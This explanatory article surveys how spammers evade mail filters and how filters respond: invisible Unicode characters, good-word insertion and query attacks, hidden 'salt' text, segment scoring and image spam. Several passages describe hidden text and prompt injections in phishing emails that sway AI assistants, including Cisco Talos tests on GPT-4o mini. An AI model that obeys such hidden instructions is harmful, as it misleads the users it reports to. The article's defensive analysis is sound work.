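The filter finished second overall in the 2006 spam competition at TREC, an annual American evaluation of text-processing systems. The organisers measured how often a random spam message scored lower than a random legitimate one. On the public English mail this happened 0.06% of the time or less, against 0.3% for the median entry, but on one of the two private collections the filter did slightly worse than the median. Its best results were on Chinese mail, though so many filters did well there that Sculley and colleagues suspected a flaw in the collection. The tests did not separate disguised messages from plain ones, so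 they show that character pieces make a good filter but not how much of the benefit comes from undoing disguises. *Relaxed Online SVMs*, an entry in the 2007 competition, reported consistently good results with pieces of exactly four characters.

A more recent approach keeps whole words but gives similar spellings similar representations. Google's RETVec, which Bursztein and colleagues describe, has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes the Unicode number of each as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then turns these digits into a list of 256 numbers that represents the word.

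The developers trained this network on words from 157 languages, most of them with random typing errors. Each batch contained two versions of the same word, and training moved their lists closer together and the lists of different words further apart. "Mortgage" and "m0rtgage" should therefore end up with nearly the same list, even if nobody has used that misspelling before. The spam classifier works from these lists, so it treats the two words almost alike.

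In the test with the news classifier, an attacker who could keep trying succeeded 44.8% of the time when the classifier used RETVec, compared with 67.8% and 71.3% when it used the sub-word methods.

Google (2023) reported that replacing the old tokeniser in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and cut the model's computation on Google's specialised chips by 83%. Bursztein and colleagues explain that the 38% is a reduction in the amount of spam missed. With both models set to block 0.80% of legitimate mail, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which implies that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from disguised words, because RETVec also improved accuracy on ordinary text.

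### Restoring the text before scoring it

A provider can remove disguises before the filter scores a message, instead of making the classifier tolerate them. This is called normalisation, and it converts different spellings and encodings of the same visible text to one form. Graham-Cumming's POPFile already did some of this in 2003. It removed HTML comments and rejoined the words they had split, and it merged letters separated by a repeated space or symbol, so that "M O R T G A G E" became "mortgage". A modern normaliser would also delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones. If it fully undoes a disguise, the disguised message is guaranteed to get the same score as the plain one.

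Deciding which substitutions to undo is difficult. A "1" may stand for an "i" or an "l", or it may be a one, and a filter that changed every zero to an "o" would garble prices and phone numbers. Cyrillic letters are normal in a Russian email. A safer filter converts Cyrillic letters only when they appear inside an otherwise Latin word, or scores both the original and the converted text and uses the higher score.

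Graham-Cumming found a trick in which spammers set the message in narrow table columns, so that the words read normally across the screen but the email's code contained only vertical fragments of them. He concluded that filters would probably need to work out how a message looks when displayed.

Some filters now use optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into characters. The filter displays the message as a mail program would, takes a picture and scores the text it finds there. Invisible characters leave no trace in the picture, a Cyrillic "а" generally comes out as a Latin one, and the table columns line up into words. Visible misspellings remain, so OCR has to be combined with a classifier that tolerates them. OCR also takes far more computation than reading the code, and Dalmiere and colleagues warn that this is a considerable burden for a service handling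 mail in bulk. Differences between an email's code and what it shows on the screen can also be informative, and their analysts found many of the tricks by looking for them.

### The "funding" campaign of 2026

Phishers had been putting invisible characters into words for years. In 2021 Microsoft described a steady rise in emails with soft hyphens and similar characters inside keywords. Some campaigns put them in every word, and especially in the names of Microsoft products. Another campaign that year, posing as a voicemail notice, broke up its keywords with extra letters set at font size zero.

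The much larger campaign that Microsoft reported in September 2026 used a different set of characters, Unicode's "tag" characters. These are invisible copies of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, originally meant for marking the language of a text. They were largely forgotten until security researchers began using them to hide instructions in documents. A person sees nothing unusual, but an AI assistant that processes the raw text may follow the hidden instructions. Microsoft found the campaign while looking for emails that contained such instructions.

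Its first detection rule matched every email that contained a tag character, so it kept catching legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales. In Unicode, each of these emojis is a plain flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell out a code for the country. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as mail from security systems and people testing the technique.

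On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The researchers checked a sample for hidden instructions and found none. The messages offered business loans and credit, and had a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A filter looking for that exact word would miss it, and a sub-word tokeniser might split it into "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding".

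The number of matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. (TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* noted that Microsoft also gave 11 February as the peak, but that date comes from a chart covering only the first days of the campaign.) Volume was heavy on weekdays and almost nothing at weekends. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply after 15 May, and a trickle continued until mid-June.

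The mail appeared to come from about 150 web domains with names made from words like "capital", "boost" and "funding", but the senders relayed it through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. The service's good reputation made the messages harder to tell from ordinary advertising. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own checks give the same result with or without invisible characters. If that was already true in February, the disguise didn't help the senders get past ActiveCampaign.

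TNW judged that the evasion had failed. According to Microsoft, parts of its filter that did not depend on catching the tag characters flagged more than 99% of the messages. These parts included checks on the sender and the links, text classifiers and tests for forged identity. This is strong evidence that the disguise did not defeat Microsoft's system as a whole, but weaker evidence that it failed against the text classifier, since the filter would have flagged a message from a suspicious domain even if the disguise had lowered its text score. One percent of the busiest day's volume is nearly 24,000 messages, and other providers may have had weaker defences. The senders kept using the characters for three months, perhaps because they worked somewhere, or perhaps only because adding them took no effort.

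Microsoft advises providers to normalise text before looking for suspicious words, and to treat tag characters as a strong warning sign because so few legitimate emails contain them. A provider should record any tag characters, except those in the three flags, before removing them. If a normaliser deletes them without recording them, the filter recovers the word "funding" but loses what may be better evidence of spam.

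A rule of this kind stops matching as soon as the sender drops the trick. The security company Fortra described the wider campaign in September 2025, before the senders used tag characters, and the campaign continued after they had largely stopped using them.

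## Adding innocent words

A sender who wants to keep "cheap mortgage" unchanged can lower the score by adding words typical of legitimate mail, which researchers call good-word insertion. Suppose the invented filter has learned a weight of −1.0 for both "agenda" and "thanks", meaning each word is about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The message "cheap mortgage agenda" scores 1.5, so the filter still blocks it. But "cheap mortgage agenda thanks" scores 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1.2.

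Adding innocent words works because the filter sums the weights of all the words in a message, regardless of where they appear or what they refer to. A reader still recognizes a mortgage offer when the word "agenda" appears three lines below it. This method also leaves the payload intact, while a misspelling makes it look odd.

Some filters score a message using only its most indicative tokens. Graham's filter uses fifteen, and SpamAssassin's uses 150. Adding neutral words doesn't affect these filters' scores, so the sender needs words with strongly negative weights. These are hard to find because the weights are based on other people's mail.

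### Guessing the right words

By 2003 spammers were adding random dictionary words, or passages from books and news articles, to their messages. Graham found that neither did much against his own filter. Most of the random words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter treated them as roughly neutral. The passages resembled neither spam nor his usual mail. Random sender names made spam easier to catch, because none of the many strangers who wrote to him had been named Krystal or Louella.

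*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes Graham's 2002 argument that the most helpful words for getting spam past a filter are the terms a recipient uses at work and the names of their friends. These words differ between recipients, he argued, and spammers have no way to find them out. Graham-Cumming's 2004 test supported this. He added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got past the POPFile filter.

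Ordinary English words did better in another test from 2004. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took a very short advertisement for a program that removes spyware and added between 10 and 400 random words to it. They made 1,000 versions of each length and ran them through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", did much worse:

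| Words added | Dictionary words: passed as legitimate | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: passed as legitimate | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 228 |
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, as it still passed 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words. CRM114 may have held up because it looks at sequences of words, and common words in random order don't form the phrases that people write. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test emails had very few headers. Most statistical filters rely heavily on headers, so SpamBayes would probably have done better on real mail.

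Lowd and Meek tested the attack more thoroughly in 2005, using the naive Bayes and logistic regression filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek counted an attack as successful if it got half of the blocked spam through.

To compare the two filters, they rescaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers the score by 1% of the amount required to get that message through, and adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. They estimated the number of words needed from the average weight of the words on each list, and some of the estimates are larger than the list itself.

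Random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam. By 2004 most email was spam and a lot of it contained random words, so the filters had learned to treat such words as weak evidence of spam. Earlier spammers' use of the trick had made it ineffective for later ones, as had happened with "V1agra".

The next attack used the most frequent words in four collections of English: Reuters news articles from 1987, written and spoken British English, and messages from the Usenet discussion groups in 1992. The last attack compared these collections with a public archive of spam, and chose words that were common in the English texts but rare in the spam. An attacker can do this without seeing anybody's mail. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through:

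| Source of the words | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, logistic regression | Words rare in spam, naive Bayes | Words rare in spam, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

A thousand extra words would make most advertisements far too long, but 112 is about one paragraph. The best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use can't be sure that so few will be enough. Even so, these results count against Graham's argument, at least for a filter that serves many people. Such a filter learns from everyone's mail, and the words common in that mail are fairly easy to guess.

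### Testing words on the filter

An attacker who can find out which messages arrive doesn't have to guess which words to add. Graham-Cumming showed this in 2004 by sending himself 10,000 copies of a short spam message, each with different random words. Each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when someone opens the message. Whenever a copy got through, he used its words to train a second filter, which gradually learned which words helped a message get past the first.

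The experiment produced a short list of words that each got the message into his inbox. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), the words included "Berkshire", "Marriott" and "wireless", and completely surprised him. One commenter on Slashdot, a technology news site, pointed out that the words would be useless against anybody else's filter, so a spammer would need a separate list for every recipient. Another thought that a filter would soon learn the unchanging part of a message that arrived thousands of times.

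There may be an easier way to attack an individual. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, looked at the uncommon words near his email address on the web and found that about 40% of them had appeared only in his legitimate mail. Using nearby words worked less well than sending 10,000 messages, but a program that collects addresses from web pages could collect these words at the same time.

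Lowd and Meek saw that sending random words works poorly when the original message scores far above the filter's threshold, because the filter blocks nearly every copy and the attacker learns almost nothing from each one. They therefore started from a message that the filter only just blocks.

Suppose that "offer" has a weight of 0.3 in the invented filter. The attacker turns a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time, sending each version as a query until the filter's answer changes. The message "cheap" scores 1.0 and gets through, but "cheap offer" scores 1.3 and is blocked. Since the second message is only 0.1 above the threshold, adding any word with a weight of −0.1 or lower will get it through. The attacker tries each word in a dictionary separately and keeps the ones that work.

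This can fail if the last word added has a large weight. If that word had been "mortgage" instead of "offer", the message would have been 1.3 above the threshold, and even "agenda" would have looked useless. Lowd and Meek found that such failures were rare with real filters, which have many words with small weights. The attacker can also start again from a different pair of messages.

This first method finds words that help, but it doesn't show which help most. In the second method, the attacker adds a spam word to the borderline message, which raises its score, and then tries the good words again. Only the good words that outweigh the spam word still get the message through. By repeating this with other spam words, the attacker can narrow the list to the most powerful good words.

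Lowd and Meek ran each method 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The averages below are again for getting half of the blocked spam through:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: queries | Logistic regression: words added | Logistic regression: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
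| Most powerful good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

An attacker needs about 59,000 more queries to cut the added words from 59 to 29 against naive Bayes. Few spammers would need to do this, since 59 words is only a short paragraph. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

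### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Logistic regression let through less ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but an attacker who could query the filter needed only about a third as many words to beat it, because its largest weights were larger. On the rescaled measure, the most negative weight in the logistic regression filter was −0.63, so a single word could supply 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13. An attacker would therefore need to add at least two words to get that message past logistic regression and at least eight to get it past naive Bayes.

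The difference probably comes from how the two methods treat related words. Naive Bayes counts them all in full, so a typical spam message gets a high score from many words, and no single word can do much to offset it. Logistic regression gives large weights to the most informative words and small weights to the rest, so a few words have a lot of influence.

The average negative weight was almost the same in both filters, at about −0.02, so an attacker who picks helpful words blindly gains little from attacking logistic regression instead of naive Bayes. Without queries, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat, since fewer than 300 words from any of the four collections were enough. Logistic regression, the more accurate filter, was easier to beat only for an attacker who could search for its largest weights.

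Designers can limit the weights a filter gives to words. Lowd and Meek trained a second logistic regression filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, and attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words than attacks on the first. It was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

### Keeping the answers from the attacker

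Graham-Cumming thought that query attacks were easy to stop by denying the attacker feedback. Mail programs can block remote images, and mail servers can avoid sending error messages that reveal the filter's decision.

This works well for a filter on one person's computer, but much less well for a large mail service, where a spammer can open an account, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker had this kind of access. The words found this way would also work on every other account that shares the filter, so the Slashdot objection no longer applies. A provider can still watch for accounts that receive thousands of nearly identical messages, but the attacker can spread the tests over many accounts.

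Lowd and Meek also considered detecting spam by looking for lists of unrelated words, but they expected attackers to respond by copying paragraphs rich in good words from the internet, or by having a language model write sentences around such words. They found only frequent retraining effective, because words that spammers overuse soon stop counting as good.

Retraining a filter on reported spam full of innocent words may make it treat those words as suspicious in legitimate mail too. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Henry Stern and colleagues, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%, and in another from 94% to 84%. The researchers suggested giving common words a neutral weight, since an attacker can easily guess them.

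### Text that the recipient doesn't see

A paragraph of unrelated words under an advertisement may make the reader suspicious, so spammers often hide it. *Invisible Ink* (2003), an entry in Virus Bulletin's catalogue of spammers' tricks, describes hiding words meant to confuse a filter in white text on a white background. Graham-Cumming called the trick a "spammer favourite". In his 2004 example, the only visible word was "Viagra", and the hidden text was a friendly note from a mother to her son about dinner the night before.

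Security companies now use the term "text salting" for good-word insertion in which the filter reads the added text but the recipient does not see it. Some also use it for putting invisible characters inside suspicious words. Most methods of hiding the added text use CSS, which controls the appearance of web pages and HTML emails. A sender can make the text transparent, set its font size to zero, move it off the edge of the screen or put it in a box with no height.

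Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published reports on the technique in January and March 2025, and later analyzed emails it had monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. Senders put most of the salt in the message body, but some in attachments, headers and the preview line that many mail programs show next to the subject. An email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield had a hidden preview line about soup recipes. A fake PayPal message contained the hidden sentence "Great news, we've got your order".

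Salt can also mislead other parts of a filter. An English phishing email imitating the American tool shop Harbor Freight contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's software misidentified its language. If a filter uses different rules for different languages, a mistake like this could make it apply the wrong ones.

Cisco Talos studied emails that its customers had reclassified during about a month in the summer of 2025. It found some common methods of hiding content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. The sample may not be typical of email in general, because it contained only messages that customers thought the filter had got wrong. Legitimate senders also hide things, such as tracking images and alternative layouts for phones.

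In July 2026, Barracuda, which sells email filters, reported a much larger campaign. It had detected more than a million phishing emails with text salting since April. The emails seemed to come from shops and offered rewards, points or gift cards that were about to expire. The senders used hacked websites or look-alike domains and set them up to pass the usual checks on a sender's identity. The hidden text was random stories, everyday conversation or notes about a project. It was full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book", meant to outweigh words such as "rewards", "expires" and "card".

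The senders used several hiding methods at once, so the text would stay invisible if a mail program ignored one of them. According to Barracuda, attackers can now use AI to write endless stories like these for free, and every email can be different. This removes a weakness of the old word lists, because a filter can't learn to recognise a passage it will never see again, though it can still learn which words the stories have in common.

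Barracuda's report doesn't show how often the trick succeeds. The million emails Barracuda detected show that attackers think the trick is worth using, or at least that it has no downside for them. But the salt failed to hide those emails from Barracuda, and the report doesn't estimate how many others got through, or how many of the detected ones would have got through without the salt. The report also ends with an advertisement for Barracuda's own product, so its claims about the danger to other filters need independent evidence.

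### Why hidden words can sway a language model

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, so innocent words can affect it even though the model has no table of word weights and "puppy" doesn't subtract a fixed amount from a score. Barracuda gives the example of an email that puts a dangerous link and the 20 words around it inside a 400-word story that the recipient can't see. A model that receives the email's source code gets the story too, and if someone asks it what the email is about or how risky it seems, most of the text suggests a harmless answer.

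The source code also contains the instructions that hide the story, so a model could in principle work out what the recipient sees. It would have to track colours, sizes and positions through a lot of code, and Barracuda says models often don't do this unless someone has trained or told them to ignore hidden text.

Cisco Talos tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using a fake notice about an expiring Outlook password. Given the email's full source code, the model labeled the email "neutral". After the researchers added a short hidden text, the label changed to "positive". In a second test, hidden text changed the model's label for the email's purpose from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting".

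Both examples use the same email and a model that is now old. They show that hidden text can change a model's description of an email, but Cisco Talos did not test whether a complete filter would have let the email through. A newer model might recognise the hidden text as suspicious. Cisco Talos describes the effect on email filters as "underexplored".

Attackers have also started hiding instructions for the AI assistants that summarise people's mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another campaign that Barracuda analysed, though the company did not say how large it was. The visible part of the email tried to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, and the hidden part could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Salt contains no instructions and only changes the mix of words, so a filter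 that looks for suspicious commands won't find it.

### Scoring only what is displayed

An obvious defense against both tricks, recommended by Barracuda and Cisco Talos, is to remove hidden text before the filter or the language model processes it. If the software removes exactly the text that recipients can't see, salt has no effect on the text score, however well the attacker chose the words.

It is difficult for a filter to work out what recipients can see. In SpamAssassin's *Bayes can be circumvented by faking invisible or near-invisible text* (2004), one of the developers pointed out that a spammer could instead write visible text that the filter would classify as hidden. The filter would then discard the advertisement and score whatever was left. He soon produced a message that SpamAssassin classified as invisible but Firefox displayed, and concluded that the filter would need something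 close to a complete system for displaying web pages. Filters that take a picture of the message now have such a system.

Discarding hidden text can also remove evidence that a message is spam. The developers tested three versions of SpamAssassin's statistical filter. One ignored hidden words and another kept separate records for them, and each let 270 spam messages through. The third treated hidden words like any others and let 261 through. All three blocked two legitimate messages. The difference is too small to prove that counting hidden words helps, but ignoring them clearly didn't improve the filter. An earlier test had seemed to show a 7% reduction in missed spam, but this was partly due to a programming error.

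The likely reason is that most salt in 2004 was random words. One participant in the discussion said these words usually made the filter more certain that a message was spam, and didn't want to lose such a useful sign. The ordinary stories that Barracuda found in 2026 would probably help a filter less.

A filter that scores only the displayed text can still use the presence of hidden text as separate evidence. It should count as a warning sign, but not as proof. In one day's mail, a SpamAssassin test for invisible text matched 10.7% of spam and 2.4% of legitimate messages. A statistical filter trained on those figures would give hidden text a weight of log(10.7 / 2.4), or about 1.5. The word "mortgage" has the same weight in the invented filter, and is enough by itself to block a bank's letter.

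Displaying the message first lets a filter remove hidden text, but not innocent words that the spammer leaves visible. The spammer can put these words far below the advertisement, where few people will scroll, or in small print at the bottom. Some readers may notice them and become suspicious.

### Scoring a message in parts

Visible good words would matter less if they couldn't cancel out the rest of the message. Graham suggested in 2003 that a filter could check whether the suspicious words were all close together. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a filter that splits each email into segments and blocks the email if any segment looks like spam. If the invented filter did this, "cheap mortgage" would be one segment, scoring 2.5, and "agenda thanks" would be another, scoring −2.0. The first score is above the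 threshold, so the filter would block the whole message.

Their filter uses logistic regression to estimate a spam probability p for each segment, and combines the estimates as follows:

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Multiplying together each segment's probability of being legitimate gives the probability that every segment is legitimate. If one segment has a spam probability of 0.95, the message has a spam probability of at least 0.95, whatever the other segments contain. Training doesn't require segment labels. The program adjusts its weights to classify whole messages correctly, assuming that a spam message has at least one spam segment and a legitimate message has none.

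Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half, since spammers usually put good words at the beginning or the end. Another separates words more typical of spam, words more typical of legitimate mail and neutral words. The other two compare the message with the average spam message and the average legitimate message, and derive one segment from each comparison.

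They used 36,674 emails from the public collection for the 2006 TREC competition and divided them by date into eleven groups. They trained each filter on one group and tested it on the next. In each test they added up to 500 good words to half of the spam messages. They chose these words from a list of 1,000 that were much more common in legitimate mail than in spam. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used, because a real spammer wouldn't know which words to choose. They set every filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

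| Filter | Spam caught, no words added | Spam caught, 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Segments by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Projection on the average messages | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Subtraction of the average messages | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression on the whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine, another weighted sum | 98.4% | 53.1% |
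| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since half of the spam was unaltered, the 50.0% for naive Bayes suggests that it missed nearly all of the altered messages. The filter that grouped words by type caught most of them. That filter puts added good words in the legitimate segment, which leaves the spam segment unchanged.

Splitting a message by position works much less well. A long enough block of good words fills one half of the message and spills over into the other, and the two-halves filter started to get noticeably worse after about 50 added words. Jorgensen and colleagues then attacked it by putting three good words before and after every six words of the original message. This reduced the share of spam it caught from 67.3% to 50.6%. The added words make the message harder to read unless the sender hides them.

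They also tested a filter that has no word weights. It builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, then assigns each message to the class whose model compresses it more. With its usual settings, the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of an email, so it missed many of the good words added at the end. When it read 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught fell to 62.7%. Spammers could get around the shorter limit by putting the good words first.

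The best segment filter also did badly when Jorgensen and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge by adding to every spam message all the good words that the filter used. The filter that grouped words by type caught 74.3% of the spam, and only 77.2% of the messages it blocked were spam. This was far better than logistic regression on whole messages, which caught 5.7%, but the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. They did not think a real spammer could know so much, though Lowd and Meek had shown how to learn much of this by querying the filter.

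The researchers then removed the neutral and legitimate segments, leaving only the words typical of spam. Good words had no effect on this filter, because it never counted them. But it caught at most 75.7% of spam, even without an attack. Words typical of legitimate mail help a filter recognise an ordinary letter that happens to contain a suspicious word. In the invented filter, a bank's letter with the words "mortgage" and "thanks" scores 0.5 and gets through. If the filter didn't count "thanks", it would score the letter 1.5 and block it.

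## Putting the message in an image

A spammer can keep every suspicious word out of the text by putting the offer in an image. Suppose an email contains an image that reads "cheap mortgage" with the typed words "agenda thanks" below it. The invented filter scores only the two typed words, for a total of −2.0. An email with no typed words would score zero. Most mail programs display the image automatically, so the recipient can read the offer as easily as if it were typed.

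Spammers can put their message in an image, which researchers call image spam. A text filter then has none of the offer's words to examine. The image can link to a website, but a tip to buy a certain company's shares doesn't need a link.

Gilmer and colleagues show a real example of image spam. The spammer made the image from scratch, so there is no original to measure its distance from. A proof that a classifier withstands small changes to known images would therefore not cover it.

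### Two years of image spam

The security company IronPort estimated that image spam grew from 1% of all spam in 2005 to 21% by July 2006, according to *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) reported that the share of spam with images in their own mailboxes at the University of Cagliari rose from 4% between October 2004 and August 2005 to 25% between April and August 2006.

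Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) reported that image spam peaked at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007. The share then fell to 37% in March, 27% in April and 16% in May. Other companies measured lower peaks, probably because each counted its own customers' mail, but they found the same steep fall. IBM reported more than 40% in the winter and almost none by the summer.

Better filters are the most likely explanation for the decline in image spam. An IronPort product manager gave this explanation in Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007), but a director at the security company Marshal called it only a possible reason in techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007). Spam as a whole did not decline. Symantec still classified about 65% of email as spam in May, and it found an increase in messages linking to pictures on websites.

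Spammers also put their messages in other types of files. PDF files carried nearly 20% of spam at their peak that summer but less than 1% by the end of August, according to Symantec figures in eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*. *1 billion messages not served* (Swidler, 2007) describes spam in documents and spreadsheets, and an audio file promoting a stock.

Image spam came back briefly in 2008 and 2009, when it reached about 13% of spam in some weeks, and again in December 2013. The 2013 senders made little effort. IBM found that they used the same image for six days on average and put faint text below it, often from Wikipedia, to mislead filters that count words. IBM guessed that the senders expected filters to be unprepared after a gap of nearly five years.

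### Reading the words in the picture

The obvious defence is to extract the words with OCR and score them like any other text. Fumera and colleagues tested this on their own spam and on SpamArchive, a public collection of spam that users donated. They took legitimate mail from the energy company Enron's archive. They trained a support vector machine on the typed text of older emails and tested it on newer ones, using a commercial OCR program to read the images.

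The table shows the share of image spam that the classifier missed. The researchers chose each threshold on separate mail, so as to keep the share of legitimate messages blocked under a limit:

| Spam collection | Limit on legitimate mail blocked | Typed text only | Typed and image text | Image text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mailboxes | 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Own mailboxes | 1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
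| SpamArchive | 5% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| SpamArchive | 1% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 22.9% |

The classifier caught most image spam without reading the images, because many senders had also left recognisable spam in the typed text. With the stricter limit, it did best when it ignored the typed text of any email with an image, probably because innocent typed words could then no longer offset the offer in the image.

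OCR mistakes made little difference. When the researchers supplied the correct words by hand, the classifier missed 24.6% of the image spam in their own mail under the stricter limit, compared with 25.3% with OCR. A few mistakes even helped, because the words OCR misread were financial terms that also appeared in Enron's legitimate mail.

None of the legitimate emails contained images. The study therefore can't show how many newsletters or scanned letters such a filter would block.

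### Distorting the picture

Fumera and colleagues had found no distorted text in spam images, but they expected spammers to start distorting text as CAPTCHAs do. Websites use these puzzles to tell people from programs by showing letters that people can read but software, at the time, often could not. Spammers soon adopted the technique. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) copied three kinds of distortion from real spam and measured how each affected SpamAssassin.

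The filter had an optional OCR module that searched pictures for listed words such as "stock". If it found one, it added 3 points towards the usual limit of 5. The researchers took 1,779 spam emails and replaced the picture in each with one that the module recognised every time. They then distorted this picture at ten strengths, keeping it readable to people.

Random colours in the text and background worked quickly, and at full strength they made the module miss every image. It also missed every image when enough thin lines in the background colour cut through the letters. The module still recognised about 66% of images in which letters were shifted up and down over coloured shapes.

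The complete filter did much better. Its text classifier and online checks, such as lists of known spam sources, still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages when the OCR module contributed nothing. On the original spam images, the module raised the share caught from 80.8% to 86.8%. It recognised only about a quarter of the images, and most of those emails would have been blocked anyway. A better OCR program would have read more of the images. The results included no legitimate mail, so the false positive rate is unknown.

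Distorting the text in an image can also give a spammer away, as the misspelling "V1agra" did. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) proposed a detector that looks for signs of distortion instead of reading the words. It converts the image to black and white and checks for broken letters, letters that run together, and specks around them. A spammer then has to choose between clean text that OCR can read and distorted text that looks suspicious. Fumera and colleagues pointed out that phishers have less choice, because a fake bank notice has to look clean.

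Other classifiers used the general look of an image. In 2005, C.-T. Wu and colleagues described one that checked for banners, computer-drawn graphics and embedded text. It caught about 81% of spam images and wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate ones, which is too many for a busy mail service.

Reza Rajabiun of COMDOM Software considered the computing power needed for OCR the most pressing difficulty with image spam, and noted that many administrators simply restricted emails with images. In 2007, Mark Dredze and colleagues proposed a classifier that used simple image features to save time, as a less drastic solution.

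### Making every copy different

A filter can avoid analysing the same picture twice by computing a short code, or fingerprint, from each known spam image and blocking any file with the same fingerprint. This is fast and hardly ever blocks a legitimate image, but changing one pixel produces a different fingerprint. By July 2006, according to IronPort, spammers had software that varied the size, colours, background and fonts of each copy. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) distinguishes these random changes, which defeat fingerprints, from the distortion that defeats OCR.

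In *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues (2007) looked for images nearly identical to known spam. They reasoned that a spammer who alters one image for millions of recipients can't change it too much without spoiling the message. Once other methods have caught one copy, a filter can search for the rest.

Their simplest filter sorts the pixels of an image into 64 ranges of colour and records the share in each. The distance between images x and y is

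d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₆₄ − y₆₄|

The program sets its threshold at the distance from the known spam image to the nearest of 100,000 legitimate images, and treats any new image within that distance as another copy of the spam. Two further filters work the same way, but one compares a coarse grey version of the picture and the other compares the directions of its edges.

The researchers collected 1,071 spam images in 178 batches from seven email accounts. They gave the system one image from a batch and counted how many of the others it found. They also ran it on 10 million photographs from the website Flickr to count false positives:

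| Rule for blocking an image | Spam copies found | Legitimate images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Colour filter alone | 84.7% | 0.087% |
| Any of the three filters matches | 96.1% | 0.173% |
| Filters vote | 88.9% | 0.0007% |
| All three filters match | 63.6% | 0% |

Voting worked well because the filters rarely misclassified the same legitimate image. But holiday photographs don't look much like advertisements, and the company logos and banners in ordinary mail would probably cause more false positives.

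Distance is useful here because the defender can measure it from the copy already caught. It doesn't help with the first copy of a new design.

### Pictures without image files, and QR codes

An email can display a picture without containing an image file, because the coloured cells of an HTML table can form one. Four coloured squares make a passable Microsoft logo, and a fine grid of black and white cells can make a working QR code, the square pattern that a phone camera turns into a link. A filter that runs OCR only on image files misses both. To catch them, it has to examine a picture of the message as displayed.

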